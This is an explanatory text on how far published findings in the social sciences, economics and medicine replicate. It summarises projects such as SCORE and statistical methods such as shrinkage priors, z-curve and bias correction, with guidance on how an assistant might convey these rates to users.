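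Tyner and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,900 papers from 62 well-known social and behavioural science journals, spread evenly over journals and over the years 2009 to 2018. They made 1,500 of these eligible for replication and looked for teams with the right expertise. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164. They collected new data for 98 of these and used existing data that the original researchers had not, such as another survey, for the other 66. Reviewers, including an original author if one agreed, checked each plan before the team registered it. The median power to detect the published effect was 99.6%.

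The teams tested 274 claims, usually one per paper but sometimes several. Of these claims, 55.1% replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and in the original direction. The rate was 49.3% when every paper counted equally, so that each claim from a paper with ten tested claims counted as a tenth of a paper. Users usually ask about one paper, so the rate by paper is the more natural starting point.

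The effects shrank even more than in the 2015 psychology project. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation accounted for, which fell from about 6% to about 1%. Four out of five papers had a smaller effect when replicated.

Some shrinkage in effect sizes was inevitable, because the teams retested only positive claims and significant results tend to be overestimates. But most of the selection for significant results must have happened before SCORE began. When Tyner and colleagues listed every claim in 200 of the papers, positive or not, they estimated that 90% were significant.

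The table compares five of the projects by the same criterion, a significant result in the original direction.

| Project | Findings retested | Replicated | Size of effects compared with the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 97 | 36% | about half |
| Economics experiments (2016) | 18 | 61% | about two-thirds |
| *Nature* and *Science* experiments (2018) | 21 | 62% | about half |
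| Brazilian laboratory biology (2026) | 45 | 20% | about a tenth |
| SCORE, social and behavioural sciences (2026) | 164 papers | 49% | about two-fifths |

### Thirteen ways to count a success

Significance in the original direction is only one definition of a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to the same replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Eight of the 13 are listed below. Some definitions require information that not every paper provides, so the percentages cover slightly different sets of papers.

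| Question | Papers that pass |
|---|---|
| Are the original and new results significant when combined? | 75% |
| Could the new effect be as large as one the original study had a reasonable chance of detecting? | 69% |
| Is the new estimate within the range that the original predicts, allowing for error in both? | 51% |
| Do the researchers involved judge that the finding replicated? | 51% |
| Is the new result significant and in the original direction? | 49% |
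| Is the new estimate inside the original study's 95% confidence interval? | 39% |
| Do the new data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1? | 35% |
| Is the original estimate inside the replication's 95% confidence interval? | 29% |

One replication can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a team repeats the anagram study with 800 students instead of 80, and the goal writers solve an average of 0.5 more anagrams than the others, with p = 0.02. The result is significant and in the original direction, so the study replicated by the usual measure. The new estimate also lies inside the original study's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with its data. That interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 2.7, because a sample of 80 students is too small to estimate the effect precisely.

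The replication's interval is much narrower, from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the original estimate of 1.4 is well outside it, so the replication failed by that measure. It also failed the test in the second row of the table, which statisticians call "small telescopes". This test compares the new estimate with the effect size that the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting, which is about 1.0 anagrams here. The new estimate of 0.5 is significantly below that. Goal-writing may well help a little, but the original experiment was too small to have detected an effect that small except by luck.

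A user who asks whether goal-writing has any effect should hear about the significant replication, and the 49% rate is relevant to that question. A teacher deciding whether to spend class time on it needs to know that the published gain was almost three times too large. The 29% and 39% rates are closer to the teacher's question.

The 75% rate is the easiest to misuse. It combines the replication with the original result, which was always positive because the teams chose only positive claims. If selective reporting inflated the original result, it also inflates the combined one. Tyner and colleagues point out that this measure is useful only when it is safe to assume there was no such bias. In the 2015 psychology project, combining the results in the same way gave 68%, almost double the 36% from the replications alone. Someone can therefore make a field look good or bad by choosing among respectable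 measures, so an assistant should say which one it is using.

### Do disciplines differ?

Using a field's replication rate makes sense only if fields have different rates. SCORE provides the best comparison because Tyner and colleagues used the same procedures in six disciplines. The last column of the table gives an approximate 95% range for each rate, treating each paper as a single success or failure.

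| Discipline | Papers replicated | Rate | Median r, original and replication | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 17.0 of 36 | 47.2% | 0.24, 0.10 | 32% to 63% |
| Economics | 10.2 of 24 | 42.5% | 0.28, 0.13 | 25% to 62% |
| Education | 8.2 of 13 | 63.1% | 0.15, 0.11 | 37% to 83% |
| Political science | 7.8 of 15 | 52.0% | 0.16, 0.05 | 29% to 74% |
| Psychology | 28.4 of 58 | 49.0% | 0.29, 0.11 | 37% to 62% |
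| Sociology | 9.2 of 18 | 51.1% | 0.10, 0.03 | 30% to 72% |

Tyner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in replication rates among the six disciplines (P = 0.76). If all six had the same underlying rate, chance would produce differences at least this large about three times in four. Education's observed rate was much higher than that of economics, but three of the disciplines had fewer than 20 papers and the ranges overlap heavily.

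Partial pooling moves a group's rate further toward the overall rate when the groups barely differ. Developers who applied it to the table would get a figure close to 49% for every discipline. If an assistant quoted 63% for an education paper and 43% for an economics paper, the difference would be noise.

The disciplines could still differ. Researchers would need to retest about 90 papers in each discipline to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between replication rates of 43% and 63%, and SCORE had only 24 in economics and 13 in education. Counting by claim instead of by paper gives a wider range of rates, 45.5% to 71.4%, but chance could still easily explain the differences (P = 0.13).

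Projects also give different rates for what sounds like the same field. The rate for psychology was 36% in the 2015 project and 49% in SCORE. For economics, it was 61% in the 2016 project, which covered only laboratory experiments, and 42.5% in SCORE, which included finance and studies that used existing data. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance, so there is little reason to argue over which number is right. But someone who wants to dismiss or defend an economics paper can choose the rate that supports their view.

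### Differences inside a field

Differences between kinds of finding within psychology are easier to detect. The Open Science Collaboration split its 97 positive findings in several ways:

| Original finding | Replicated | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social psychology | 14 of 55 | 25% |
| Cognitive psychology | 21 of 42 | 50% |
| Main or simple effect | 23 of 49 | 47% |
| Interaction | 8 of 37 | 22% |
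| p below 0.001 | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| p from 0.001 to 0.02 | 6 of 31 | 19% |
| p from 0.02 to 0.04 | 6 of 23 | 26% |
| p above 0.04 | 2 of 11 | 18% |

A main effect is an overall difference between conditions, such as the gap between students who wrote goals and those who didn't. An interaction occurs when one thing changes the effect of another, for example when writing goals helps anxious students more than calm ones. Researchers usually need much larger samples to detect interactions reliably, which may be why they replicated less often.

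A simple comparison of proportions gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the gap between social and cognitive psychology, and about 0.02 for the gap between main effects and interactions. The original p-value best separates the findings that replicated from those that didn't. Nearly two-thirds of findings with p below 0.001 replicated, against fewer than a quarter of the rest, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. Above 0.001, the rate hardly changes, so in this sample a finding with a p-value of 0.01 was no more likely to replicate than one with a p-value of 0.04. Each group contains few findings, so the true replication rate could fall more gradually as p-values rise.

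These splits overlap, so an assistant cannot treat them as separate evidence. The social psychology studies had weaker original effects, and cognitive psychologists more often measured the same person under several conditions, which raises power. Part of the gap between the subfields may therefore come from differences in the strength of the evidence. The Collaboration also looked at many possible predictors, and some may have stood out by chance. More surprising findings replicated less often. The original team's experience and expertise made almost no difference, so an assistant has reason not to give much weight to an author's fame.

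The anagram study reports a main effect (47% of these replicated), probably belongs to social psychology (25%), and has a p-value above 0.02 (24%). Ninety-seven findings are too few to estimate a replication rate for studies with all three features, but the p-value alone puts this one well below either overall rate for psychology. An assistant would learn more about the user's paper from its results than from its discipline.

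### Checks on the original data

SCORE also tested whether other researchers could get the published results from the original data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get them from the authors for 24%. They assessed 145 papers and got at least approximately the published result for 72%. (The Center for Open Science's summary, with slightly different counts, gives 74%.) The rate was 88% when they had the authors' data and code, and 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources. If papers without available data count as failures, the overall rate is 17.5%.

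Unlike replication rates, data sharing clearly varies by discipline. Miske and colleagues could get authors' data for 54% of political science papers, 39% of economics papers and 3% of education papers. They suspect journal rules explain part of the gap, since far more journals in economics and political science required authors to share data. An assistant should not treat open data in a discipline as a sign that its findings replicate, because SCORE's results don't show that the two go together across disciplines.

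*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026), the robustness part of SCORE, found that 74% of reanalyses supported the original conclusion, but that analysts of the same study often disagreed. All the analysts supported the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half did in 80. Conclusions from experiments were more robust than those from observational studies, where analysts have more choices to make. Robustness again appeared similar across disciplines.

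Newer papers from stricter journals do better. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 papers from 2022 and 2023 in leading journals that require authors to share data and code. They could reproduce the results of 85%. When they changed the analysis in reasonable ways, 72% of the significant estimates remained significant in the same direction. That figure was 78% when they measured the supposed cause differently, but 45% when they measured the outcome differently.

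Brodeur and colleagues also report that 87% of estimates held up when reanalysts brought in new data, such as later waves of the same survey. That is about twice SCORE's 42.5% replication rate for economics, but most teams chose their own paper from a shortlist, and a later wave of the same survey is usually an easier test than a new study. Brodeur and colleagues call their sample highly selective. An assistant that presented 87% as the replication rate of economics would give false reassurance.

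### What the rates leave out

Replication projects tend to repeat cheaper studies. In the 2015 psychology project, many of the studies that no team took on required macaques, people with autism or brain scanners. In SCORE, teams completed replications for 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, or 11%, and psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of those completed. The Brazilian organisers excluded any experiment that would cost more than about $1,300 to repeat. Nobody knows which way this biases the rates. Expensive studies might replicate more often because researchers take more care over them, or less often because high costs keep samples small. If a user asks about a brain-imaging study or one that followed children for twenty years, the assistant should add that the available rates come mostly from cheaper research.

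The rates also provide little evidence about findings of no effect, because SCORE excluded them and the 2015 project retested only three. If a user pastes in a paper that reports a treatment made no difference, the assistant should not apply the 49% rate to it, but it should not assume the finding is reliable either.

Most of the evidence is also old. The 2015 project used papers from 2008, and SCORE's sample stopped at 2018. Miske and colleagues found that the share of the 62 journals in the SCORE sample that required authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% by mid-2025. Findings from recent papers may replicate more often as a result, but the projects so far cannot show this. Across the ten years SCORE covered, Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend in replication by year of publication (P = 0.14).

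The Center for Open Science's *Replicability Project: Health Behavior* covers health research published between 2015 and 2024. Teams had until 1 December 2026 to report their replications, and the Center plans to release all the outcomes that month. The current round uses only existing data, such as long-running surveys and public health databases, so its replication rate may not apply to health experiments.

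By contrast, Protzko and colleagues reported very high replicability for new findings in the social and behavioural sciences in 2023. The journal later retracted the paper, so its figures are not evidence that better methods have solved the problem. Other articles may still cite it, so an assistant that learned the figures from them would need to know about the retraction.

Even a careful replication may test something slightly different from the original. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used Barack Obama in its materials. Someone repeating it today could keep Obama or replace him with either the current US president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why Obama mattered to the original claim.

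SCORE's results suggest that such differences are not rare. If the true effect in a replication is zero or goes in the original direction, the replication should be significant in the opposite direction at most 2.5% of the time. That would be at most about 4 of the 164 papers, but there were 16. In some cases the effect may have reversed in a new population or a new decade, and in others one of the two teams may have made a mistake. An assistant that reports a failed replication should therefore say where and when the replication took place and how large it was.

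Most fields have no comparable rate. The projects described above cover the social and behavioural sciences, cancer biology and three laboratory methods in Brazil. None of them sampled chemistry, climate science or large clinical trials, and they give no evidence that chemists' findings replicate at the same rate as psychologists'. Instead of applying the 49% to a chemistry paper, an assistant would do better to say that it knows of no measured rate and to judge the paper by its methods and by other studies of the same question.

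## What statistical estimates of bias and effect size add

In fields without a measured replication rate, statisticians can use published results to estimate how many unfavourable results are missing from the literature and how likely a finding is to hold up if someone repeats the study. These estimates cover areas where replication projects have done little, including clinical trials and observational economics. But they require stronger assumptions than replications do, and different methods can rank the same two fields in opposite orders.

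### How statisticians detect missing results

Suppose goal-writing really adds 0.5 anagrams, and journals publish only significant results. A team with 40 students needs a gap of about 1.9 anagrams to reach significance, so any benefit it publishes will be nearly four times the true one or more. A team with 2,000 students needs a gap of only about 0.26, so it will usually publish an estimate close to 0.5. Statisticians can plot the published gains against their standard errors, which measure how imprecise each estimate is, and see the gains rise as the studies get smaller. They can then fit a curve through the points and use it to estimate the gain at a standard error of zero.

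Statisticians can also estimate publication bias by comparing the number of results on either side of the significance threshold. Without such bias, p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 should be about equally common in studies of anagrams. If a literature contains 60 results just under 0.05 and 20 just over it, researchers or journals have probably held back non-significant results. A statistician would estimate that non-significant results were a third as likely to be published as significant ones, and would count each published non-significant result three times to compensate.

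With both methods, a real difference between studies can look like bias. A researcher with 40 students can help each of them write a thoughtful goal, while one with 2,000 will probably send out an online form. Goal-writing might then work better in the small studies, and the correction would remove part of a real effect. Some methods also have technical flaws. *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (2025) recommends against a popular set of tests that judge a group of studies by its significant p-values.

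### Correcting 68,000 meta-analyses

Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) made the largest comparison of fields in *Footprint of Publication Selection Bias on Meta-Analyses*. They reanalysed over 68,000 meta-analyses, each combining the results of several studies on one question, with more than 700,000 estimates in total. They used both clues, averaging over several models of bias and giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. For each meta-analysis, they started with even odds that the average effect was not zero, then calculated that probability from the data with and without a correction for bias.

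| Field | Meta-analyses | Median probability of an effect, before and after correction | Overestimation factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 327 | 99.9%, 29.7% | 2.16 (1.69 to 2.64) |
| Environmental sciences | 199 | 99.8%, 70.7% | 1.78 (1.42 to 2.13) |
| Psychology | 605 | 98.9%, 55.7% | 1.39 (1.24 to 1.55) |
| Medicine | 67,386 | 38.0%, 29.7% | 1.62 (1.60 to 1.64) |

The overestimation factor is the average reported effect divided by the average corrected one. If an economics meta-analysis reports an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations, which is typical for the field, dividing by 2.16 leaves about 0.09. The team calculated these factors assuming that an effect exists. Allowing for the possibility of no effect would make them larger.

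After correction for bias, a typical economics meta-analysis that started with a 50% probability of an average effect ends at 29.7%, so the evidence leans weakly against one. This does not mean that 29.7% of economic effects are real. The uncorrected figure was so high partly because economics meta-analyses are large, with a median of 66 estimates each, compared with 18 in psychology and 5 in medicine, so a small bias in every estimate adds up. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that bias inflated the evidence for an effect by a median factor of 11,369 in economics and 30 in psychology, although the inflation per estimate was larger in psychology (1.27) than in economics (1.15).

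Medicine's small drop is also ambiguous. Its meta-analyses had little evidence for an effect to begin with, so there was less room for a drop. The median probability that a medical meta-analysis suffered from publication bias was 48.9%, close to the team's starting assumption of 50%, so the data provided very little evidence about bias in the typical case. The median in economics was 87.9%. Medicine still had the least inflation when the team compared meta-analyses with similar numbers of estimates, which suggests that the difference is at least partly real. Medical researchers more often register their trials in advance. They also report many outcomes, such as side effects, that they have no wish to find significant.

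Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge that real differences between studies can produce the same patterns as bias, but they argue that a pattern found across many meta-analyses clearly indicates bias. This argument is convincing if the other explanations vary from topic to topic, but less so if small studies throughout a field tend to use more intensive treatments, because the pattern would then recur even if researchers published every result.

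An assistant should not use any of these probabilities as its credence in a single paper, because they concern the average effect across many studies of the same question. But they do show a risk in the advice to look for a meta-analysis. If an economics meta-analysis has not corrected for bias, its result may be much less certain than it appears, and the assistant should say so.

### Building a prior from a collection of z-values

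To assess a single paper, the assistant needs to know how large true effects tend to be in studies of that kind. Someone who knows only that a study is a psychology experiment already knows quite a lot about its likely effect. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error of estimates*, van Zwet and Gelman (2020) call it a mistake to assume, as researchers often do, that they have no such information because nobody has run their exact study before.

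They work with z-values. A z-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a z-value of 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05. In the anagram study, the gap of 1.4 has a standard error of about 0.67, so z is about 2.1. The true effect divided by the standard error is the signal-to-noise ratio. Nobody can observe this ratio, but each z-value equals the ratio plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because the amount of noise is known, statisticians can subtract it from the spread of z-values to find the spread of the ratios:

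1. Collect z-values from studies that nobody selected for being significant. For psychology, van Zwet and Gelman used 86 of the 2015 replications, which the teams reported whatever the outcome.
2. Describe these z-values as a mixture of two bell curves centred on zero, one narrow and one wide.
3. Subtract 1 from the variance of each curve, which is the square of its standard deviation. For psychology, this takes the narrow curve's variance from 1.49 to 0.49 and the wide curve's from 17 to 16. The prior is then a mixture of 57% "weak" studies, whose signal-to-noise ratios have a standard deviation of 0.7, and 43% "strong" ones, with a standard deviation of 4.
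4. For a new study, calculate how likely its z-value would be in each group, and adjust the 57% and 43% accordingly.
5. Within each group, multiply the reported estimate by V / (V + 1), where V is the group's variance from step 3. Then average the two answers using the adjusted shares.

The table works through a psychology result with z = 1.96.

| | Weak studies | Strong studies |
|---|---|---|
| Share before seeing the result | 57% | 43% |
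| Share after seeing z = 1.96 | 58% | 42% |
| Fraction of the estimate to keep | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Chance that the true effect has the opposite sign | 13% | 3% |

The average fraction to keep is 0.58 × 0.33 + 0.42 × 0.94, or about 0.59, which means dividing the estimate by 1.7. Statisticians call this reduction shrinkage. Averaging the bottom row the same way gives about a 9% chance that the effect goes in the opposite direction. With the anagram study's slightly higher z-value, the estimated gain shrinks from 1.4 anagrams to about 0.85.

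The shares barely changed in this example because a z-value of 1.96 is about equally common in both groups. A z-value of 5 would almost never come from a weak study, so the same prior would divide the estimate by only about 1.06. The field's record therefore affects a borderline result a lot and a strong one very little, whereas a flat field discount would reduce both by the same proportion.

Van Zwet and Gelman repeated the exercise with 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come last before a drug's approval. The prior from these trials divides an estimate at z = 1.96 by only 1.15 and leaves a 3% chance that its sign is wrong. Companies rarely pay for a phase 3 trial unless earlier results were promising, and the trials are big enough to measure effects fairly precisely.

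Medical results in general need more shrinkage than phase 3 results, and the amount is much closer to what psychology needs. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) used 23,747 randomised trials of all kinds from the Cochrane Database, the main collection of systematic reviews in health care. They estimate that a just-significant result typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7. (Van Zwet and Gelman's calculation, which averages slightly differently, gives about 1.6 for these trials.) The median trial had only a 13% chance of detecting the true effect, although most researchers plan for 80% or 90%. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn suggest that many treatments work less well than people hope.

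The hardest part of building the prior is finding a collection of results that selective reporting has not distorted. If non-significant results are missing, true effects will look larger than they are, and the prior will shrink new estimates too little. Van Zwet and Gelman recommend using replications, studies that journals accepted before the results were known, and meta-analyses that include unpublished work.

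Because the prior depends on the standard error, the estimate depends on whether the data are analysed in stages or all at once. An assistant that analysed 100 participants and then updated on another 300 would get a different estimate from one that analysed all 400 together. Van Zwet and Gelman accept this inconsistency to get a default that works for many kinds of study. They offer it for routine use, and someone with better information about a particular question should use that information.

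### Predicting replication from the original p-value

Vu and Faridani also combine a field's distribution of true effects with the original result, but they estimate the distribution from published findings after correcting for publication bias. For a result with p = 0.05, their estimates of the chance of a significant repeat in the same direction, with the same sample size, range from 0.10 to 0.25:

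| Experiments | Chance of replication at p = 0.05 | At p = 0.01 | Share that replicated in the original project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.25 | 0.40 | 61% |
| Psychology | 0.22 | 0.37 | 36% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 0.10 | 0.23 | 62% |

The experiments from *Nature* and *Science* had the highest measured replication rate, 62%, but the lowest predicted chance of replication at p = 0.05. Both can be true because a third of the experiments had p-values below about 0.0001 and the replications used much larger samples. Someone who applied the 62% rate to a barely significant *Science* paper would be far too confident that a replication of the same size would succeed.

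For a given p-value, the estimates do not depend on the amount of publication bias. Suppose researchers obtain 1,000 results with a p-value of 0.04, and 250 of them would be significant again in a replication. If journals publish 90% of results with that p-value, readers see 900, of which 225 would replicate. If journals publish only 10%, readers see 100, of which 25 would replicate. The share is a quarter either way because editors who choose by p-value treat all 1,000 results alike. Publication bias changes how many papers with p = 0.04 a reader sees compared with papers at p = 0.4. Vu and Faridani therefore attribute low replicability at a given p-value to small effects and small samples.

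Bias still matters at an earlier stage, when statisticians estimate the distribution of true effects from published papers. The argument also assumes that researchers report the p-value honestly. Vu and Faridani show that nudging a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049 hardly matters, since results at the two values have nearly the same chance of replicating. But Chen and colleagues, whose medical analysis relies on a similar assumption, mention a worse case in which a researcher calculates 20 z-values and puts only the largest in the abstract. Correcting for unpublished papers won't fix that, so an assistant should still ask whether the anagram researchers registered their analysis in advance.

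Vu and Faridani tested their predictions on 70 studies that had been replicated and that researchers had bet on in prediction markets. For this test, they accounted for the replications' larger samples. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25.

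| | Vu and Faridani's model | Prediction markets |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.188 | 0.226 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 0.217 | 0.190 |
| Average, with equal weight for each field | 0.216 | 0.220 |

The model used only the published test statistics, while the bettors could read the papers and draw on their knowledge of the subject. The model was also well calibrated, so findings it gave a 30% chance, for example, replicated about 30% of the time. Market prices somewhat overestimated the chance of replication. But a difference of 0.004 across 70 studies is too small to show that the model is better, and the markets did better on the *Nature* and *Science* experiments.

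For an assistant, it is more useful to compare the model with the flat field discount. If the 70 studies replicated at the same rates as the projects they came from, a forecaster who gave every study its project's overall rate would have scored about 0.235 on average. The model would then have improved on the flat rate by about 0.02, with most of the gain in economics. In psychology, the flat forecast would have scored about 0.23, slightly better than both the model and the markets. The flat forecaster would have had an unfair advantage, since nobody knew the rates until the replications were finished. Even so, the result should lower expectations of how precisely anyone can predict which findings will replicate.

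### Right direction, failed replication

In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) argue that people draw overly pessimistic conclusions about science from a low chance of replication. In a field where every study had a true effect exactly twice its standard error, about 52% of studies would reach significance, and so would about 52% of exact repeats. That replication rate is close to SCORE's 49%, yet almost none of the significant results would point in the wrong direction.

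To find out whether real fields look like this, they assembled a database called BEAR (Benchmarks of Empirical Accuracy in Research) and analysed 16 collections from it, covering about 180,000 studies in medicine, economics, psychology, ecology and other areas. They used the same method of removing noise from z-values and also corrected for missing non-significant results. For a result with z = 1.96, they estimate a 30% to 44% chance that an exact repeat would be significant in the same direction. They estimate an 85% to 97% chance that the original direction is correct, although their table gives 81% for one set of psychology meta-analyses. Among all significant results, including strong ones, the direction is right at least 96% of the time in every collection.

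They conclude that the replication rate is a poor measure of a field's quality, and they reject the true-or-false model that Ioannidis and Bird used. They argue that effects are rarely exactly zero, and that researchers who don't know an effect's size can't design studies so that the chance of a significant result is always either 80% (if there is an effect) or 5% (if there is none).

Van Zwet and colleagues limit this optimism to research that readers have no strong reason to distrust. They list serious problems such as selective analysis, fraud and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers. Their figures apply best to a preregistered study that was analysed as planned. For such a study with a z-value between 2 and 3, they expect roughly a 90% chance that the estimated effect is in the right direction and a 50% chance that a repeat of the study would be significant. An assistant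 reading an abstract often cannot tell whether the study meets these conditions.

Getting the direction right is also a fairly low bar. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack made this point about an earlier version of the model in *Response to van Zwet's Concerns about Z-Curve* (2026), on the blog Replication Index. If a programme reduces smoking by 1%, a study that reports a reduction counts as correct, even if it reports a far larger one. If the programme increases smoking by 1%, the same report counts as an error. Schimmack sees no real difference between the two cases, because in both the programme does almost nothing. A coin toss would also get half of all directions right, so 81% is less impressive than it looks. (Schimmack also complained that the earlier model assumed there was no publication bias. The 2026 version corrects for it.)

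Lang (2025), in *How Credible Is the Credibility Revolution?*, modelled results from leading economics journals and estimated that in 65% of the cases where a test only just rejects "no effect", there probably is no effect. Van Zwet and colleagues analysed Lang's collection and found that barely significant results (z = 1.96) have the right direction 96% of the time. These estimates cannot both be right. If 65% of the barely significant effects were practically zero, about half of those would have the reported direction by luck, so at most about 68% of all barely significant results could have the right direction. The dispute is therefore also about how many of the effects economists study are negligible, not only about which error to count.

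Vu and Faridani explain that many different distributions of true effects would produce almost identical sets of published results, so those results alone may not show which distribution is correct. The chance of replication, however, is nearly the same for all of them. Chen and colleagues add that, of their estimates, only the chance of a correct direction has a meaning that depends on whether some effects are exactly zero. An assistant can therefore give a replication probability with more confidence than a probability that the direction is right.

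Fields may also differ in how many of their effects are negligible. Vu and Faridani define a near-null effect as one so small that a repeat experiment of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it in the right direction. They estimate that 16% of economics experiments with p = 0.05 have near-null effects. A failed repeat would raise that estimate only to 21%, while a successful one would lower it to 2%. For the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, the estimate before any repeat is 76%. If that is correct, barely significant findings there could have the right direction no more than about 83% of the time, which is below the range van Zwet and colleagues give. The 76% comes from only 21 experiments, but it is a reason not to apply the optimistic figures to every field.

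### When real replications fall short of the models

All of these models assume an exact repeat, with a new sample from the same population and nothing else changed. In *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences*, also on Replication Index, Schimmack compared such predictions with the results of the 2015 psychology project and SCORE. He used z-curve, a method he helped develop, which estimates the strength of a group of studies from their significant z-values alone. For 222 original findings, z-curve predicted that 68% would be significant again in same-sized repeats, and the lower limit of the 95% interval was 59%. Only about 43% were, although many of the replications used larger samples, which should have raised the rate.

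Findings with stronger original evidence were still more likely to replicate. The model's expected replication rate rose from 54% for barely significant results to over 90% for z-values above 5, and the observed rates rose too. But findings with z-values between 2 and 3.5 replicated significantly less often than the model predicted, and so did some of the strongest findings.

Schimmack looked more closely at the 36 findings with z-values above 6, which should almost always replicate. He had two AI models, ChatGPT and Claude, rate how closely each replication matched the original in its participants, materials and design. Of the 24 close matches, 21 succeeded (88%), compared with 6 of the other 12. One of the three failures among the close matches was a study of plumbing firms that chose names beginning with "A" or a number to come first in the Yellow Pages. By the 2020 replication, customers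 were using Google, so the finding may well have been true at the time of the original study.

This analysis is small and exploratory, and if the replication reports also gave the outcomes, those may have influenced the ratings. Schimmack concludes that true effects were often smaller in the replications than in the original studies. Another possibility is that some of the original z-values were too high because researchers chose their analyses after seeing the data. That would fit the shortfall among the weaker findings, since researchers who do this often stop once they reach significance.

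The models in BEAR have the same problem. For significant claims from SCORE's papers, van Zwet and colleagues estimate a 73% chance of success in an exact repeat, well above the 49% of papers that replicated. An assistant that quoted the 73% would be giving the chance of success for an ideal repeat rather than for a study another team might actually run.

The gap matters most for results that are barely significant, where the available models give very different answers:

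| Model | Data behind the estimate | Chance that a just-significant result would be significant again |
|---|---|---|
| Vu and Faridani | Original findings in the 2015 psychology project | 22% |
| Van Zwet and Gelman's prior | 2015 psychology replications | 27% |
| Van Zwet and colleagues (BEAR) | 2015 psychology replications | 31% |
| Van Zwet and colleagues (BEAR) | Original claims from SCORE's papers | 41% |
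| Replication Index (z-curve) | Original findings in both projects | 54% |

The 27% follows from the prior above. The 54% covers a range of z-values just above 1.96, so it should be somewhat higher than the others. In the 2015 project, 24% of findings with p-values above 0.02 replicated, and the replications usually had larger samples than the originals. The lower estimates in the table are closer to that observed rate. Two of the three lowest come from replications, which teams reported whether or not the results were significant. An assistant should prefer priors based on such replications where they exist, and for the anagram study, about one in four still looks reasonable.

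Schimmack also used z-curve to estimate how many of the 222 findings could be false positives. If D is the discovery rate, the share of all studies, published or not, that reach significance, then the share of significant results that are false is at most (1/D − 1) × 0.05/0.95. Schimmack estimated D at 48%, which gives a maximum of 6%. The low end of the interval for D, 17%, gives a maximum of 26%. Even at 26%, false positives could explain no more than about half of the failed replications.

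Criticisms of z-curve weaken the 6% limit on false positives more than they weaken the 68% prediction. Van Zwet ran 100 simulations of z-curve, reported in *Concerns about the z-curve method* (2026) on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. The method's 95% intervals for the discovery rate contained the true value only 65% of the time, while its intervals for the replication rate always did. Schimmack replied that the method goes wrong mainly when most of the studies have high power, which users can spot in the data and which is rare in psychology. Chen and colleagues, who include van Zwet, also found that z-curve's intervals were often too narrow.

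### Economics and medicine in different orders

These methods don't rank fields in roughly the same order, as they would if they all measured a single quality, reliability. The table compares economics with medicine, using economics meta-analyses and Cochrane trials for the two estimates from BEAR.

| Measure | Economics | Medicine | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured replication rate | 61% for laboratory experiments, 42.5% in SCORE | No comparable rate for clinical trials | Unknown |
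| Overestimation factor | 2.16 | 1.62 | Medicine |
| Fall in the median probability of an effect after correction | 70 percentage points | 8 percentage points | Medicine |
| Median probability of an effect after correction | 29.7% | 29.7% | Equal |
| Chance that an exact repeat is significant, at z = 1.96 | 40% | 30% | Economics |
| Chance that the direction is right, at z = 1.96 | 96% | 90% | Economics |

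Bartoš and colleagues and van Zwet and colleagues both took their medical results from Cochrane, and their economics collections overlap, so different samples of papers cannot easily explain the conflict. But they measured different things. Economists often have data on thousands of people, so their effects tend to be large compared with the standard errors. A repeat would then often be significant, and the direction would usually be right. But if economists also tend to report the more impressive of several possible estimates, the published effects can be twice as large as they should be and still be in the right direction.

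The economics figures in the last two rows may also be too optimistic. BEAR's model assumes that each estimate is unbiased, so that its only error is random, but many economics studies are observational. Suppose an economist compares people who took a training course with people who didn't, and the first group was more motivated from the start. The estimate will include the effect of motivation, and a larger sample will only make this error more statistically significant. The model would count this error as a true effect, and a replication with the same design would reproduce it.

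Vu and Faridani found a similar conflict within economics when they analysed 21,740 test results from 684 articles in top journals. For a result with p = 0.05, the chance that a repeat would also be significant was 0.34 for randomised trials and between 0.43 and 0.50 for studies that used natural events or policy rules instead of randomisation. Yet earlier research had found more signs of selective analysis in some of these studies than in the randomised trials. Vu and Faridani attribute the difference in replicability to sample size. An assistant that ranked the designs by replicability would therefore prefer the observational studies, even though some of them show more signs of bias.

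Psychology's ranking also depends on the measure and the set of studies. Of the four fields that Bartoš and colleagues studied, it has the lowest overestimation factor but the highest inflation of evidence per estimate. In BEAR, an estimate with z = 1.96 has an 81% chance of being in the correct direction for a general set of psychology meta-analyses, the lowest of all 16 collections. For research on intelligence, the chance is 96%, the same as for economics.

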